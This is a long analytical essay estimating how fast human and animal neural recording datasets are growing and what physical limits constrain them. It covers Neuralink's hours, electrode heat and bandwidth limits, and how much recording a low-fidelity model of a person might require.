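*A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) pooled academic recordings from many experiments on monkeys and people to train a single model that reads intended movements from brain activity. One man using his implant at home has produced almost twice as many hours of recordings as that entire dataset, because home use goes on for years while laboratory experiments last hours.

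Human recordings are so scarce that researchers supplement them with recordings from animals. The model in *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding* turns a paralysed person's brain activity into sentences, and part of it was first trained on recordings from more than one species, including monkeys. Since monkeys cannot talk, the benefit presumably comes from general patterns in how neurons fire.

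Neuralink's 50,000 hours are by far the largest of these collections, equal to 5.7 years of continuous recording (Łysoń 2026, *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*). If every electrode counts as one neuron, they amount to 51 million neuron-hours, ten times the figure for early 2025. Schons's estimate of 300 to 1,200 neurons per implant gives a range of 15 to 60 million. The total hours doubled about every four months until September 2025 and about every seven months after that.

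However, The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that the company built a separate model for each participant from that person's own recordings, so the hours do not form one large training set. The company described pooling data across participants as a "future direction" in a post quoted by the Indian news site ETV Bharat (2026). Each model therefore had, on average, under 2,000 hours to learn from.

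One experiment suggests that pooling data from different brains could work. Neuralink took a model trained on its ninth participant and transferred it to its second, keeping 99 percent of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) fixed. The transferred model did better than the second participant's existing system. This is encouraging for low-fidelity emulation, which would almost certainly need to combine data from many brains. But the experiment involved only two people moving a cursor, with activity recorded from the same small part of the brain.

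The practical gains so far are in convenience. Brain signals drift from day to day, so users have to keep recalibrating the software that translates them. Neuralink says its new models cut recalibration from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week for some users. A larger dataset made the models better at ignoring drift, but this provides little evidence about whether such data could support a model of how users think.

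Part of the reason is that the Telepathy implants sit in the motor cortex, which controls movement. Another part is that someone who moves a cursor for a thousand hours repeats many of the same movements, so a model learns less from the later hours than from the first ones. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* warns that larger models of this type probably won't overcome the repetitive behaviour in neural datasets.

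Home recordings have an advantage over most animal recordings because they capture everyday behavior. Neuralink's participants use their implants while they study, play games and talk to their families, whereas large-scale recordings from freely behaving animals remain limited, as Zanichelli and colleagues note. Most of the data from home use are not labeled with what the person was doing. A model can learn to predict upcoming brain activity without labels, but a model of a person would need to connect that activity with what the person saw, said and did.

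Non-invasive datasets have to be counted separately because their hours cannot be converted into neuron-hours. Meta AI trained Brain2Qwerty v2, which reconstructs typed sentences from brain signals, on recordings from nine volunteers. Each volunteer spent ten hours in a magnetoencephalography (MEG) device, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The volunteers typed about 22,000 sentences.

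That makes 90 hours, about as much as Neuralink's participants together record in a day. It is a small collection even for a non-invasive method, since hospitals routinely record far more EEG. A company could collect much more by paying more volunteers, without surgery or a regulator deciding who is ill enough to take part. Non-invasive hours could therefore grow much faster than invasive ones, but the recordings average the activity of huge numbers of neurons, and collecting more hours doesn't recover the activity of individual neurons.

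Synchron, another implant company, is trying to avoid the surgery by placing its device in a blood vessel, like the stents doctors use to hold arteries open. Fierce Biotech's *Synchron and Nvidia set sights on AI model* describes the company's plan to train a "brain foundation model" on data from its implants. Synchron's chief executive hopes to make implants as common as stents. That would greatly increase the number of people recorded, but electrodes in a blood vessel are too far from most neurons to tell their spikes apart.

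### How good have the companies' forecasts been?

Axios noted in 2024 that Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink, has a history of over-promising. The forecasts below, which can now be checked, come from Investor.bg, Basenor's *Neuralink in 2026* (2026), McGill's *2026 Annual Report*, an old headline in LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. The two rows from McGill and Basenor deserve less trust because both are weak sources.

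| Forecast or plan | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 people implanted in 2024 | 3 |
| 20 to 30 new participants by the end of 2025 | at most 18 by late January 2026 |
| More than 1,000 people implanted in 2026 | just over 30 in total by late November |
| A "3K" implant in people by 2025 | still 1,024 electrodes in autumn 2026 |
| High-volume production and almost fully automated surgery in 2026 | about nine more participants by late November |

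Neuralink missed its enrolment target for 2024 by a factor of three and came close to its target for 2025. Musk's forecast of 1,000, made about two years ahead, was too high by a factor of about 30. There are too few cases to calculate a standard discount for these forecasts, but Neuralink's plans for the coming year have been much more reliable than Musk's statements about later years.

It is harder to judge whether Neuralink kept its promise of high-volume production. The company may well have built a factory and improved its surgical robot without implanting many people, because the size of a trial depends on the regulator as well as the supply of devices. Neither change had led to a faster rise in participants by November.

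Musk said in January 2026 that an implant with three times the capability of the current one would arrive later that year. If that means 3,000 electrodes, the channel count would grow by 1.6 doublings, but only for people who receive the new device. Engadget's late November report on Neuralink's newest trial still describes the N1.

That trial, called LINK, is the next chance for participant numbers to rise. It is a pivotal trial, in which a company tries to show a regulator that a device is safe and effective enough to sell. Neuralink's earlier trials were feasibility studies, which Contrary Research describes as a way to refine the implant, the robot and the software. LINK is open to people with ALS, and the company has not announced how many it will enrol. Silverman writes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that even a successful trial would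 not automatically lead to permission to sell the implant.

Eligibility could also limit how many people receive implants. In 2024 more than 1,000 people with paralysis had signed up for Neuralink's patient list, but fewer than 100 qualified for the study. The pool is now larger because the company has since opened trials in Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates and started one for people who have lost their speech. Contrary Research says that Neuralink plans to eventually explore voluntary implants for physical or cognitive enhancement. Those would be open to people without a medical condition.

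Ashlee Vance, who has visited the company dozens of times since 2018, writes in *The Merge* that he cannot claim to know how fast brain implants will progress. Given the record, the same caution seems right for any forecast more than a year or two ahead.

### How much would 100 people record in a year?

Suppose that 100 people have implants with 1,000 working channels each, that each channel picks up one neuron, and that everyone uses the implant for four hours a day. This is about three times as many people as Neuralink has now, at about their present rate of use. In a year they would record:

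100 people × 1,000 channels × 4 hours × 365 days = 146 million neuron-hours

A hundred people recording for a year would collect 146 million neuron-hours, equivalent to recording all 86 billion neurons in one human brain for about six seconds (146 million / 86 billion = 0.0017 hours). Everything Neuralink had recorded by October 2026 is equivalent to about two seconds of such recording.

The two datasets are the same size in neuron-hours but contain very different information. Six seconds of whole-brain recording would show how all the parts of a brain interact, but only for about as long as it takes to say a sentence. A year of recordings from 100 people would cover a great deal of behaviour but omit nearly all of each brain. The year of recordings might well be more useful for a general model of human behaviour. For a model of one particular person, data from the other 99 would help only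 indirectly, and that person's own share is 1.46 million neuron-hours, equivalent to about 0.06 seconds of their whole brain.

How soon Neuralink could record 86 billion neuron-hours, the equivalent of one hour of a whole brain, depends heavily on whether its exponential growth continues. Reaching that total from its present 51 million requires 10.7 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, that would take a little over six years, until around the start of 2033. If the company instead kept adding data at its average rate over the past year, about 34 million neuron-hours annually, it would need about 2,500 years.

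In the fast version, Neuralink would have to record about 58 million hours in the final year alone with its present implant. That would require 40,000 users recording four hours a day. If each implant had 3,000 channels, it would still require more than 13,000 users.

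## What physical limits could slow the growth?

The growth curves were fitted to years when recording methods were still far from their physical limits. Engineers could keep packing electrodes closer together and scanning lasers faster, with little constraint from the brain itself. The curves therefore can't show where that progress will end.

Calcium imaging in mice may be close to the limit of how many neurons it can record. Microscopes can follow single neurons to a depth of a little over a millimetre, about the thickness of a mouse's cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues put the number of neurons in that cortex at about 8.6 million, and the record for imaging is about one million. Imaging the whole cortex would take only about three more doublings. At a doubling every two years, growth within the cortex would stop in about six years. Most of the mouse's other 60 million or so neurons lie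 in deeper regions or in the cerebellum, a tightly folded structure where the same depth limit applies.

Adam Marblestone and colleagues calculated limits like this for each main recording method in *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*. They considered what it would take to sample every neuron in a mouse brain a thousand times a second, fast enough to catch each spike. They assumed that the equipment could warm the brain by at most 2°C and displace at most 1 percent of its volume.

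The paper describes its results as first approximations, and its allowance for displacing 1 percent of brain volume is a guess. In the largest implants it cites, 96 wires displaced less than 0.1 percent of a rat's brain, and 704 wires displaced less than 0.01 percent of a monkey's.

### Electrodes and the space they take up

The voltage from a spike shrinks quickly with distance. Measurements in cats and salamanders found that it falls by a factor of about 2.7 every 28 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre). An electrode loses a neuron once the neuron's signal sinks below the background noise, which happens at a distance of roughly

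reach = 28 µm × ln(signal-to-noise ratio)

An electrode's reach, the farthest distance at which it can detect a spike, grows with the logarithm of its signal-to-noise ratio, where the signal is the strength of a spike right beside the electrode. At a ratio of 100, which was optimistic for the electrodes of 2013, the reach is 130 µm. A ratio ten times higher would extend it to only 190 µm.

In mouse cortex, a sphere with a radius of 130 µm contains about 800 neurons, but Marblestone and colleagues estimated that the software of the time could separate only about ten per electrode, and that 100 was a reasonable ceiling. If 100 neurons each fire five spikes a second, and each spike lasts two milliseconds, then on average one of them is spiking at any moment. With more neurons than that, spikes overlap most of the time.

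At ten neurons per electrode, a mouse brain needs 7.5 million electrodes, each with a wire running about 4 mm to the surface. N wires of radius r and length ℓ stay within the allowance if

N × πr² × ℓ < 0.01 × brain volume

Each wire can then be about 0.4 µm wide. Chip factories can make conductors that thin, so Marblestone and colleagues concluded that volume alone was unlikely to rule out recording a whole mouse brain.

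A human brain is harder to wire because it has about 2,900 times the volume of a mouse brain and is about 14 times as wide. If the wires lengthen in proportion, they average 57 mm. The table applies the formula to 86 billion neurons in 1,200 cubic centimetres. The last column assumes wires 10 µm wide, around the size that Marblestone and colleagues thought people might be able to insert into brain tissue.

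| Neurons separated per electrode | Electrodes needed | Widest wire within the 1 percent allowance | Space taken by 10 µm wires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (software of 2013) | 8.6 billion | 0.18 µm | 32 times the brain's volume |
| 100 (estimated ceiling) | 860 million | 0.56 µm | 3.2 times |
| about 240 (every neuron within reach) | 360 million | 0.87 µm | 1.3 times |

Even with perfect software, the wires would take up more space than the brain. The first row is also optimistic, because at the usual yield of about one neuron per electrode, recording a whole human brain would require 86 billion electrodes, or 84 million Neuralink implants.

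Besides taking up volume in the brain, implants could block its capillaries, which are about 73 µm apart. Blocking many of them could cause a stroke. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the required number of implants infeasible and expect the tissue's reaction to be prohibitive.

Electronics inside the brain could save space by letting many electrodes share one wire or by sending signals wirelessly, but the electronics give off heat.

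### Heat

Blood carries heat away from the brain. With the values that Marblestone and colleagues use for blood flow and heat capacity, it removes about 0.038 watts per gram of brain for each degree of warming:

allowed power ≈ 0.038 W × brain mass in grams × temperature rise in °C

If the brain can warm by at most 2°C, a recorder can release about 40 milliwatts of heat into a half-gram mouse brain, or about 100 watts into a 1,300-gram human brain. The human limit is nearly seven times the 15 watts the brain itself uses. Marblestone and colleagues think their simple model probably underestimates what a mouse brain can tolerate, because it ignores other ways of losing heat. A recorder can also exceed the limit briefly, because the brain takes two or three minutes to warm up.

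An electrode's signal must be amplified before a chip can digitise it, and a low-noise amplifier needs at least 60 billionths of a watt. For 8.6 billion electrodes, that comes to about 500 watts, five times the allowance. Real amplifiers draw six to ten times more current than the minimum. One of the smallest wireless sensors of 2013 used 2.5 millionths of a watt per channel, which would come to more than 21,000 watts for a whole human brain. Marblestone and colleagues concluded that electronics would have to become at least 100 to 1,000 times more efficient to record a whole mouse brain from inside it.

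Imaging also heats the brain. Two-photon microscopy, the standard way of imaging neurons below the surface, makes an indicator glow by hitting it with short, intense laser pulses. It takes at least one pulse per neuron for every sample:

10⁸ neurons × 1,000 samples per second × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per pulse = 10 watts

That is 250 times the limit for a mouse. At two samples a second, about the speed of the million-neuron recording, the same calculation gives only 20 milliwatts. But this assumes one pulse per spot, the bare minimum. With 12 pulses per spot, as in one cited experiment, even the slower recording would require 240 milliwatts, six times the limit.

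### Light and depth

Brain tissue scatters light, so a microscope loses track of where a signal came from. Light that travels straight through the tissue dwindles exponentially:

fraction still on course = e^(−depth / scattering length)

Marblestone and colleagues give scattering lengths of 25 to 200 µm for visible and near-infrared light in brain tissue. Even with a scattering length of 200 µm, only about one photon in 150 travels a millimetre without scattering, and about one in 70 billion travels five. The centre of a human brain is more than 40 mm from the surface.

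Light with longer wavelengths scatters less in tissue, so it can be used to image deeper. Ordinary fluorescence microscopy reaches depths of 200 to 300 µm, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Two-photon microscopy uses infrared light and reaches 600 to 800 µm. Three-photon microscopy uses still longer wavelengths and reaches 1 to 1.3 mm, but it is usually slower and heats the tissue more. Each step has added a few hundred micrometres of depth, while imaging throughout a human brain would require several centimetres.

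Scanning every neuron in turn is also slow. The fastest systems that Marblestone and colleagues considered could move a beam to a new spot in a ten-millionth of a second. At that speed, one pass over a mouse brain would take ten seconds, and one pass over the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about two and a half hours. Splitting the beam makes it possible to scan many spots at once, but divides the laser power among them, so each neuron's signal becomes noisier.

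Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) avoids the depth problem because radio waves and magnetic fields pass through the whole head. However, the movement of the water molecules that produce the signal limits its resolution. In the tenth of a second that a scan needs, a water molecule drifts about 37 µm, while neurons in mouse cortex are about 22 µm apart. So a standard scanner would blur neighbouring neurons together even if it could detect their activity directly instead of through blood flow.

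### Getting the data out

Recording when each neuron spikes takes at least one bit per neuron per millisecond, or about 100 gigabits per second for a mouse brain (rounding up) and 86 terabits per second for a human brain.

Carrying this much data by radio takes either a wide range of frequencies, called bandwidth, or a great deal of power. If the only noise is thermal and no signal is lost on the way, the least power that can carry R bits a second over a bandwidth B is

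power = kT × B × (2^(R/B) − 1)

where kT, the thermal energy at body temperature, is about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The ratio R/B is in the exponent, so a small shortage of bandwidth is very costly. For the mouse's 100 gigabits, a bandwidth of 4 gigahertz requires less than a milliwatt, 3 gigahertz about 140 milliwatts, and 2 gigahertz nearly 10,000 watts. At the frequencies that offer enough bandwidth, tissue absorbs more of the signal. Marblestone and colleagues therefore ruled out radio for transmitting the activity of a whole brain, even a mouse's. A human brain would need 860 times the bandwidth.

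Compression would lower the data rate. A neuron that fires five times a second is silent most of the time, so a good code could represent its activity in about 45 bits a second instead of 1,000. But compressing the data inside the brain takes computation, which adds heat.

Data transfer is the easiest limit to avoid, because it mostly disappears once the signals reach a cable. A single optical fibre can carry more than 8 terabits a second, so eleven fibres could handle the 86 terabits a second from a human brain. The hard part is collecting the signals from billions of places and bringing them to the fibres.

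### How binding are these limits?

Zanichelli and colleagues repeat many of these concerns in their 2025 report. They think whole-brain recording of single neurons is achievable in larval zebrafish and likely feasible in fruit flies, and that recording a mouse's whole cortex is at least imaginable. They see "severe physical constraints" for whole mammalian brains, and "insurmountable physical barriers with current or near-future technologies" for humans. Elsewhere they say such recordings of a human brain will never be possible.

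Their challenge for the coming decade is to record 100 million neurons at once. The mouse, which holds the record, has only about 70 million neurons, and they know of no foreseeable technology that could record them all, with the speculative exception of tiny wireless sensors. Researchers would have to record from a larger animal. At the density of mouse cortex and a depth of 1.3 mm, 100 million neurons would cover about 8 square centimetres, which is much more cortex than a mouse has.

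Physical limits could slow the growth of neural recording, but not necessarily permanently. Marblestone and colleagues found that every existing method fell short by orders of magnitude, but the limits they calculated assume particular wires, indicators and electronics. They hoped readers would find ways around those assumptions and suggested several themselves. However, relieving one limit often makes another worse.

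### Thinner and more flexible probes

Thinner probes displace less tissue. Halving a wire's width cuts its volume by three quarters, and a flexible thread can move with the brain. But very thin wires are hard to insert because they buckle easily. The force needed to buckle a wire falls with the square of its length, so a 57 mm wire buckles under about 1/800 of the force that buckles a 2 mm wire. Marblestone and colleagues suggested pulling wires into place instead of pushing them, or threading them through capillaries.

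Flexible threads can still move out of position, as some did in Neuralink's first participant. Making threads thinner also doesn't extend an electrode's range, which depends on how voltage fades in tissue, so the number of electrodes needed stays the same.

### Ultrasound

Ultrasound travels much deeper into tissue than light does, and it could also carry data. At 10 megahertz its wavelength in tissue is about 150 µm, so many small transmitters could work side by side in a mouse brain without interfering, unlike radio transmitters. Tissue weakens the signal by only a factor of about three per centimetre. Bone absorbs far more, so the receiver would need to sit under the skull or behind a special window in it.

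Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2025 claim by Forest Neurotech, a research organisation, that its ultrasound probes can image more than 30 percent of the human brain by volume, far more than any optical method can. But the probes measure blood flow, which lags neural activity by about a second, and their images have a resolution of around 100 µm. A cube of human brain that wide contains about 70 neurons. Sharper images require higher frequencies, and at 100 megahertz tissue weakens the signal 100,000-fold per centimetre. Researchers have also engineered cells to make gas-filled protein shells that reflect ultrasound differently when calcium rises. In 2023 these shells took 3.5 seconds to reach half their full signal, thousands of times longer than a spike lasts.

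Another idea is neural dust, tiny implants that draw power from ultrasound and signal nearby spikes by changing the echo. Researchers have made it work in the nerves and muscles of rodents, but not at scale in a brain. It removes the wires, but the implants take up space. Zanichelli and colleagues give a size of 50 to 100 µm. If each implant is a 50 µm cube that can tell apart the spikes of ten neurons, a human brain would need 8.6 billion implants, which would fill 90 percent of it. Even if each implant could tell apart every neuron within reach, the implants would fill nearly 4 percent of the brain, four times the allowance.

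Researchers disagree about neural dust. The 2013 analysis, whose co-authors included some of neural dust's inventors, described ultrasound as promising. David Dalrymple, another co-author, later gave a talk on uploading within ten years at Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), where he listed neural dust among the approaches he believes do not work.

### Better optical indicators

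Brighter indicators mainly reduce heat, because they need less laser light. Marblestone and colleagues calculated that quantum dots, tiny crystals that absorb laser pulses far more readily than fluorescent proteins, could reduce the 10 watts for a mouse brain to around 0.1 watts. Indicators that make their own light would need no laser at all. A mouse brain's neurons would together have to produce only about 0.1 milliwatts of infrared light, but this would use a substantial part of their energy.

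Indicators have become much faster since then. One widely used calcium indicator from 2019 takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its brightness, while a 2023 version takes 2 to 7 milliseconds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that voltage indicators would need to be orders of magnitude brighter and more durable to cover a whole mammalian brain. In 2024 a team used voltage indicators to follow just over 300 neurons in mouse cortex for more than 20 minutes.

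Depth limits optical imaging. In 2025 researchers imaged an entire fruit fly brain 28 times a second, after surgically removing the air tubes that scatter light, but the imaged volume was only about a quarter of a millimetre deep, well within a microscope's range. In a larger brain, fibres or lenses could carry light to deep neurons, but they displace tissue, as electrodes do. Dyes that make living tissue more transparent show some promise, though Zanichelli and colleagues still consider imaging a whole mouse brain infeasible. The best indicators still can't be used in people because they require genetic modification.

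Engineered cells could also record their own activity. An enzyme inside each neuron would copy DNA, making more mistakes when the neuron is active, and researchers would read the DNA later. This would need no wires, lasers or transmitters, so it would avoid nearly every limit above. The main problem is that the copies gradually fall out of step, so without some way to synchronise them they can't time events to within 10 milliseconds for longer than a few seconds. When Marblestone and colleagues wrote, nobody had demonstrated this method in neurons.

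### Recording a sample

Recording only some of the neurons relieves every constraint. Much of the brain's activity may be redundant. Neurons often fire together, a small minority produces most of the spikes, and in some areas up to 90 percent of certain types of neuron are nearly silent. A well-chosen sample might therefore capture most of what matters, although neurons that are silent during one task could be essential for another. For large brains, Zanichelli and colleagues favour the related strategy of learning how brain structure determines activity in small animals, then using that knowledge to fill in what sparse recordings miss.

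Physical limits leave room for much larger samples of neurons. About 2.7 million electrodes with wires 10 µm wide and 57 mm long would fit within 1 percent of a human brain's volume. At 2.5 microwatts per channel, the electrodes would produce about 7 watts of heat, and one optical fibre could carry their raw signals. If each electrode recorded one neuron, together they would record 0.003 percent of the brain's neurons.

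That is still about 2,600 times as many electrodes as Neuralink's current implant has, or a little over 11 doublings. The number of electrodes used in animals has recently doubled every four to five and a half years, and at that pace it would take 45 to 62 years to reach that many in humans. So the physical limits rule out recording a whole human brain with any present method, but they would not slow the growth of human electrode recordings for decades.

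## How much recording would a model of a person need?

Researchers have not agreed on how much recording would be enough to model a person. Zanichelli and colleagues say that a central question is still unresolved, namely which biological details a faithful emulation needs. The candidates range from particular proteins to the cells that surround neurons. The answer also depends on whether the goal is to copy one person's brain or only to build a model that behaves like that person.

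The table gives three possible targets. The last column shows how long it would take to reach each one by recording one person day and night through 1,000 channels, about as many as one Neuralink implant has.

| Target | Neuron-hours | Recording time |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust an existing AI model to one person | 100,000 | 4 days |
| Collect as many numbers as a large text dataset | 56 million | 6.3 years |
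| Collect enough information to fix one person's wiring | 470 billion | 54,000 years |

The choice of target can matter as much as the growth rate. The largest target here is nearly five million times the smallest, a gap of 22 doublings, or 110 years at five years per doubling.

### As many numbers as a text dataset

Developers train large language models on roughly 10 trillion tokens of text or more, so one possible target is 10 trillion numbers from a brain. Researchers often turn spikes into numbers by counting them in intervals of 20 milliseconds, which gives 50 numbers a second from each channel. With 1,000 channels, the time needed is

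10¹³ ÷ (1,000 × 50) = 2 × 10⁸ seconds, or 6.3 years

At a more realistic four hours a day, recording one person would take 38 years, but recording a hundred people would take less than five months. Neuralink's participants have produced about 9 trillion numbers by this count, if every electrode worked for all 50,000 hours. There is good reason to distrust this measure, because it implies that neural data has almost caught up with text.

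The number of tokens depends on how researchers divide the recording. At Patrick Mineault's conversion rate of a trillion tokens per million hours, Neuralink's 50,000 hours equal only 50 billion tokens, about 180 times fewer than another way of dividing the recording gives.

A model also learns much less from a neural token than from a token of text. For *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 150 billion neural tokens, each a single measurement of one neuron, from 2.3 million neurons in the visual cortex of 73 mice. At 6 to 14 measurements a second, they add up to between 3 and 7 million neuron-hours. A language model trained on as many text tokens can write fluent paragraphs, while OmniMouse predicts about a second of activity in one part of a mouse's brain, along with the mouse's running speed and the position and size of its pupil. The researchers concluded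 that OmniMouse was still short of data.

This is partly because most of the numbers are zeros. A neuron that fires five times a second leaves about nine out of ten intervals empty, so each number carries only about half a bit of information on average.

Neurons also duplicate one another's activity. Mineault and colleagues estimated how many independent patterns of activity there are in recordings from worms, zebrafish and mice. The number of patterns grows more slowly than the number of neurons:

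patterns ∝ neurons^α, with α between 0.5 and 0.91

Going from 1,000 neurons to a million multiplies the number of patterns by about 540 at the high end of the estimates and 32 at the low end. Extrapolation gives between 10,000 and a million patterns for a mouse. This wide range may come from mixing recordings of mice that were looking at things with recordings of mice left to themselves. The experiments also limit the estimates, because an animal that sees and does little will show few patterns, however many it is capable of.

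This redundancy makes the raw count misleading, though it is also what makes recording a sample of neurons worthwhile.

Coverage is a more serious problem. Another trillion numbers recorded from the motor cortex of people moving a cursor would reveal very little about how someone remembers a face or decides whom to trust. A text dataset of the same size covers almost everything people write about.

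### Enough information to fix one person's wiring

A far more demanding target is a recording with enough information to work out the wiring of one person's brain. Suppose that the brain has 170 trillion synapses and that each takes 100 bits to describe. Picking out one neuron from 86 billion takes about 36 bits. The rest would specify where on that neuron the synapse sits, what type it is and how strong it is. The total is

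170 × 10¹² × 100 = 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits

or about 2 petabytes. Both inputs are rough. Mineault and colleagues put the number of synapses at about 100 trillion, and 40 bits per synapse might be enough if its exact position doesn't matter. Those two changes would cut the total to about a quarter. The properties of the neurons themselves, such as how easily each one fires, matter much less. At 1,000 bits per neuron they would add about half a percent.

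A recording can't reveal more about the wiring than the information it contains, so there is a minimum recording time:

seconds needed = 1.7 × 10¹⁶ ÷ (neurons × useful bits per second from each)

The number of useful bits per neuron is a guess. It is at most about 45 bits a second, the information in the spikes of a neuron that fires five times a second, and some of those bits are noise. The table uses 10 bits as a middle value.

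| Useful bits per second from each neuron | 1,000 channels | 1 million neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540,000 years | 540 years |
| 10 | 54,000 years | 54 years |
| 45 (ceiling) | 12,000 years | 12 years |

Even at the maximum information rate, an implant like Neuralink's would have to record for more than 5,000 years to collect enough information for a model of a person. Recording all 86 billion neurons at 10 bits per second each would collect enough in five and a half hours.

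The table's recording times are too short because it assumes that every neuron adds new information. Suppose instead that the first 1,000 neurons are fully independent, and that beyond them the number of independent patterns grows at the rates Mineault and colleagues found. At 10 bits a second per pattern, a recording of a million neurons would then have to run for between 100 and 1,700 years instead of 54.

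The same arithmetic shows why behaviour alone can't fully specify a brain. Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate that a wide range of human behaviour conveys at most 10 bits a second for a whole person, which is the same as the table's middle value for one neuron. At that rate, an observer would have to watch someone for 54 million years to collect as many bits as the wiring contains. Speech conveys about 39 bits a second, so collecting that many bits from speech would take 14 million years. The same limit applies to a model trained on someone's diary.

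All of these are minimum times, and a recording could have enough bits but still lack the information needed to build the model. When two neurons fire together, one may be driving the other, or an unrecorded third neuron may be driving both. Zanichelli and colleagues report that passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's parameters. They want experiments that switch particular neurons on or off and measure what changes.

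There is evidence of this problem even in the tiny nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. Barry Bentley told the Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop that a synapse connects only about 1 percent of the pairs of neurons whose activity is correlated. He took this to suggest that neurons influence each other in other ways, such as through chemicals that drift between them. If so, a wiring map would also miss much of what determines neural activity.

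Synapses also change over time. After 54 years of recording, much of the wiring that the early data described would no longer exist.

However, the target may be stricter than necessary, because human brains share a lot of structure and a recording doesn't have to supply what researchers already know from other brains. If only 1 percent of the bits were unique to one person, recording a million neurons could supply them in about six and a half months, although recording 1,000 channels would still take 540 years. Nobody knows the real percentage. Scanning a preserved brain is a much more direct way to get the full wiring than inferring it from activity.

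### Adjusting a model that already exists

Low-fidelity emulation is an attempt to avoid the wiring problem. One approach is to start with a model that has already learned from text and recorded behaviour how people generally talk, reason and act. Recordings of one person would then be needed only to adjust the model to that person.

Catalin Mitelut plans to start with rodents, according to Rao, recording the electrical activity of their brains while they roam an open space. He would then use the methods behind language models to predict both what the animals do and what their brains do next. He wants to find out whether this could work without first explaining the brain's mechanisms. In a multi-year project at New York University, he has been capturing rodents' natural behaviour for several weeks at a time. He also proposes minimum criteria for the neural recordings, and a kind of Turing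 test to judge whether a model reproduces an animal's natural behaviour accurately enough.

Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads, a plan from the Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, relies on cameras and microphones instead of electrodes. Researchers would film a mouse for its whole life and infer an artificial neural network that could have produced its behaviour. They would use the network to build a virtual twin, then scan the mouse's connectome to check whether the two are functionally equivalent. To test the method, they would compare how the model of a two-year-old mouse and the real mouse reacted to new tasks. The group estimated the cost at around $10 million.

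The mouse plan collects very little information about the individual mouse. If a mouse's behaviour conveys 10 bits a second, the same rate as a person's, two years of behaviour would provide about 630 million bits. A mouse has about 70 million neurons. If each has 2,000 synapses, roughly the human average, and each synapse takes 100 bits to describe, the wiring would take 14 trillion bits, more than 20,000 times what the behaviour provides. Nearly everything in the model would therefore have to come from what mice have in common. The group seems to have understood this, because it focused the project on finding the right network architecture and wiring constraints.

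A third idea is to use brain scans. Aurelia Song, of the company Nectome, told the 2024 workshop that a model could learn from fMRI alone, much as other models learn from video. She thought adding a connectome might make it more accurate. Scanning requires no surgery, but Mineault and colleagues note that many different models can explain such coarse data equally well.

Participants at the 2024 workshop also roughly estimated that low-fidelity emulation would take four years and at least $20 million for a mouse, and seven years and $1–2 billion for a human. One working group there thought a comprehensive human model could take 20 years. These estimates don't include how many neurons or hours of recording would be needed. The working group listed the required recording resolution as one of the main technical problems, and wanted a roadmap linking the scale of the data to the quality of the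 model.

Mineault and colleagues estimate the recording needed for a different purpose, improving a large AI model with brain data. They think this would require recording a few people for at least tens of hours each, and ideally hundreds, because the recordings are noisy. Their main example is fMRI. One project scanned people as they watched six seasons of *Friends*, about 50 hours, and early results suggest that the data can improve models that process sound.

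If 100 hours were also enough for an implant with 1,000 channels, someone who used it four hours a day would record that much in 25 days. Neuralink's average participant passed 100 hours long ago. So by this standard the data for a few individuals already exist, at least for the motor cortex.

However, 100 hours that improve a general model may be far too little to make it a model of one person. At 10 bits per neuron, the recording would contain 3.6 billion bits, about one five-millionth of the number needed to describe the wiring. Nearly everything else would have to come from the model's earlier training. Where the person differed from other people in ways the recording missed, the model would generate something plausible, just as the diary model makes up a childhood memory. Mineault and colleagues expect personalised models to need more data than models of a typical animal's visual system,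 but say how much more is hard to forecast.

Early experiments have had mixed results. One group adjusted speech models using fMRI scans of people listening to stories, and the models got better at tasks that depend on meaning. Another group tried to adjust language models using scans of people making moral decisions, and found no effect. The second experiment is more relevant to AI safety, but Mineault and colleagues suggest it may have failed simply because it had too little data.

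There are cheaper ways to learn about a person than recording their brain. Among the implants that Mineault and colleagues surveyed, the fastest decoded attempted speech at about 13 bits a second, a third of the rate of ordinary speech. For most people, an hour of talking currently reveals more than an hour of recording, and it costs almost nothing. This comparison somewhat understates what implants record, because the software extracts only the information needed for one task. Still, Mineault and colleagues argue that before anyone collects brain data on a large scale, they should show that it provides either information that is impossible to get from behaviour or more bits per dollar than behavioural data does.

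### What happens when researchers add neurons and hours

Another approach is to measure how much models improve as the data grow. Stevenson and Kording did this in their 2011 paper, as Musacchio describes, by comparing two kinds of model on recordings from motor and visual cortex. One predicts each neuron's spikes from outside events, such as the direction of a movement. It treats each neuron separately, so recording more of them doesn't help. The other also uses the activity of the other recorded neurons, and its accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of their number, so going from 10 neurons to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000 would.

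Stevenson and Kording expected these gains to level off once a recording included most of the neurons that influence a given cell. Their recordings were far too sparse to show where that would happen, so extending the logarithmic trend to millions of neurons is risky.

Mineault and colleagues looked at recording time instead. They combined ten studies that modelled how neurons in the visual system respond, mostly to photographs. They scored each model by the share of a neuron's responses that it predicted, leaving out the random variation that no model could predict. An S-shaped curve fitted the scores well:

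share predicted = σ(a × log t + c)

Here t is the recording time, a and c are numbers fitted to the data, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. From these curves, they estimated how long it would take to reach 80 percent:

| Brain area | Recording time |
|---|---|
| Macaque V1 (first stage of visual processing in the cortex) | 3 hours |
| Mouse V1 | 8 hours |
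| Macaque V4 (a later stage) | 26 hours |

These surprisingly short times describe the best case, in which the models were tested on the same kinds of images they were trained on. The required recording time also rose about ninefold from V1 to V4 in macaques. The areas involved in planning and memory are even further from sensory input, and there are no comparable curves for them. If the required time keeps rising at a roughly similar rate, a few days of recording would not be enough.

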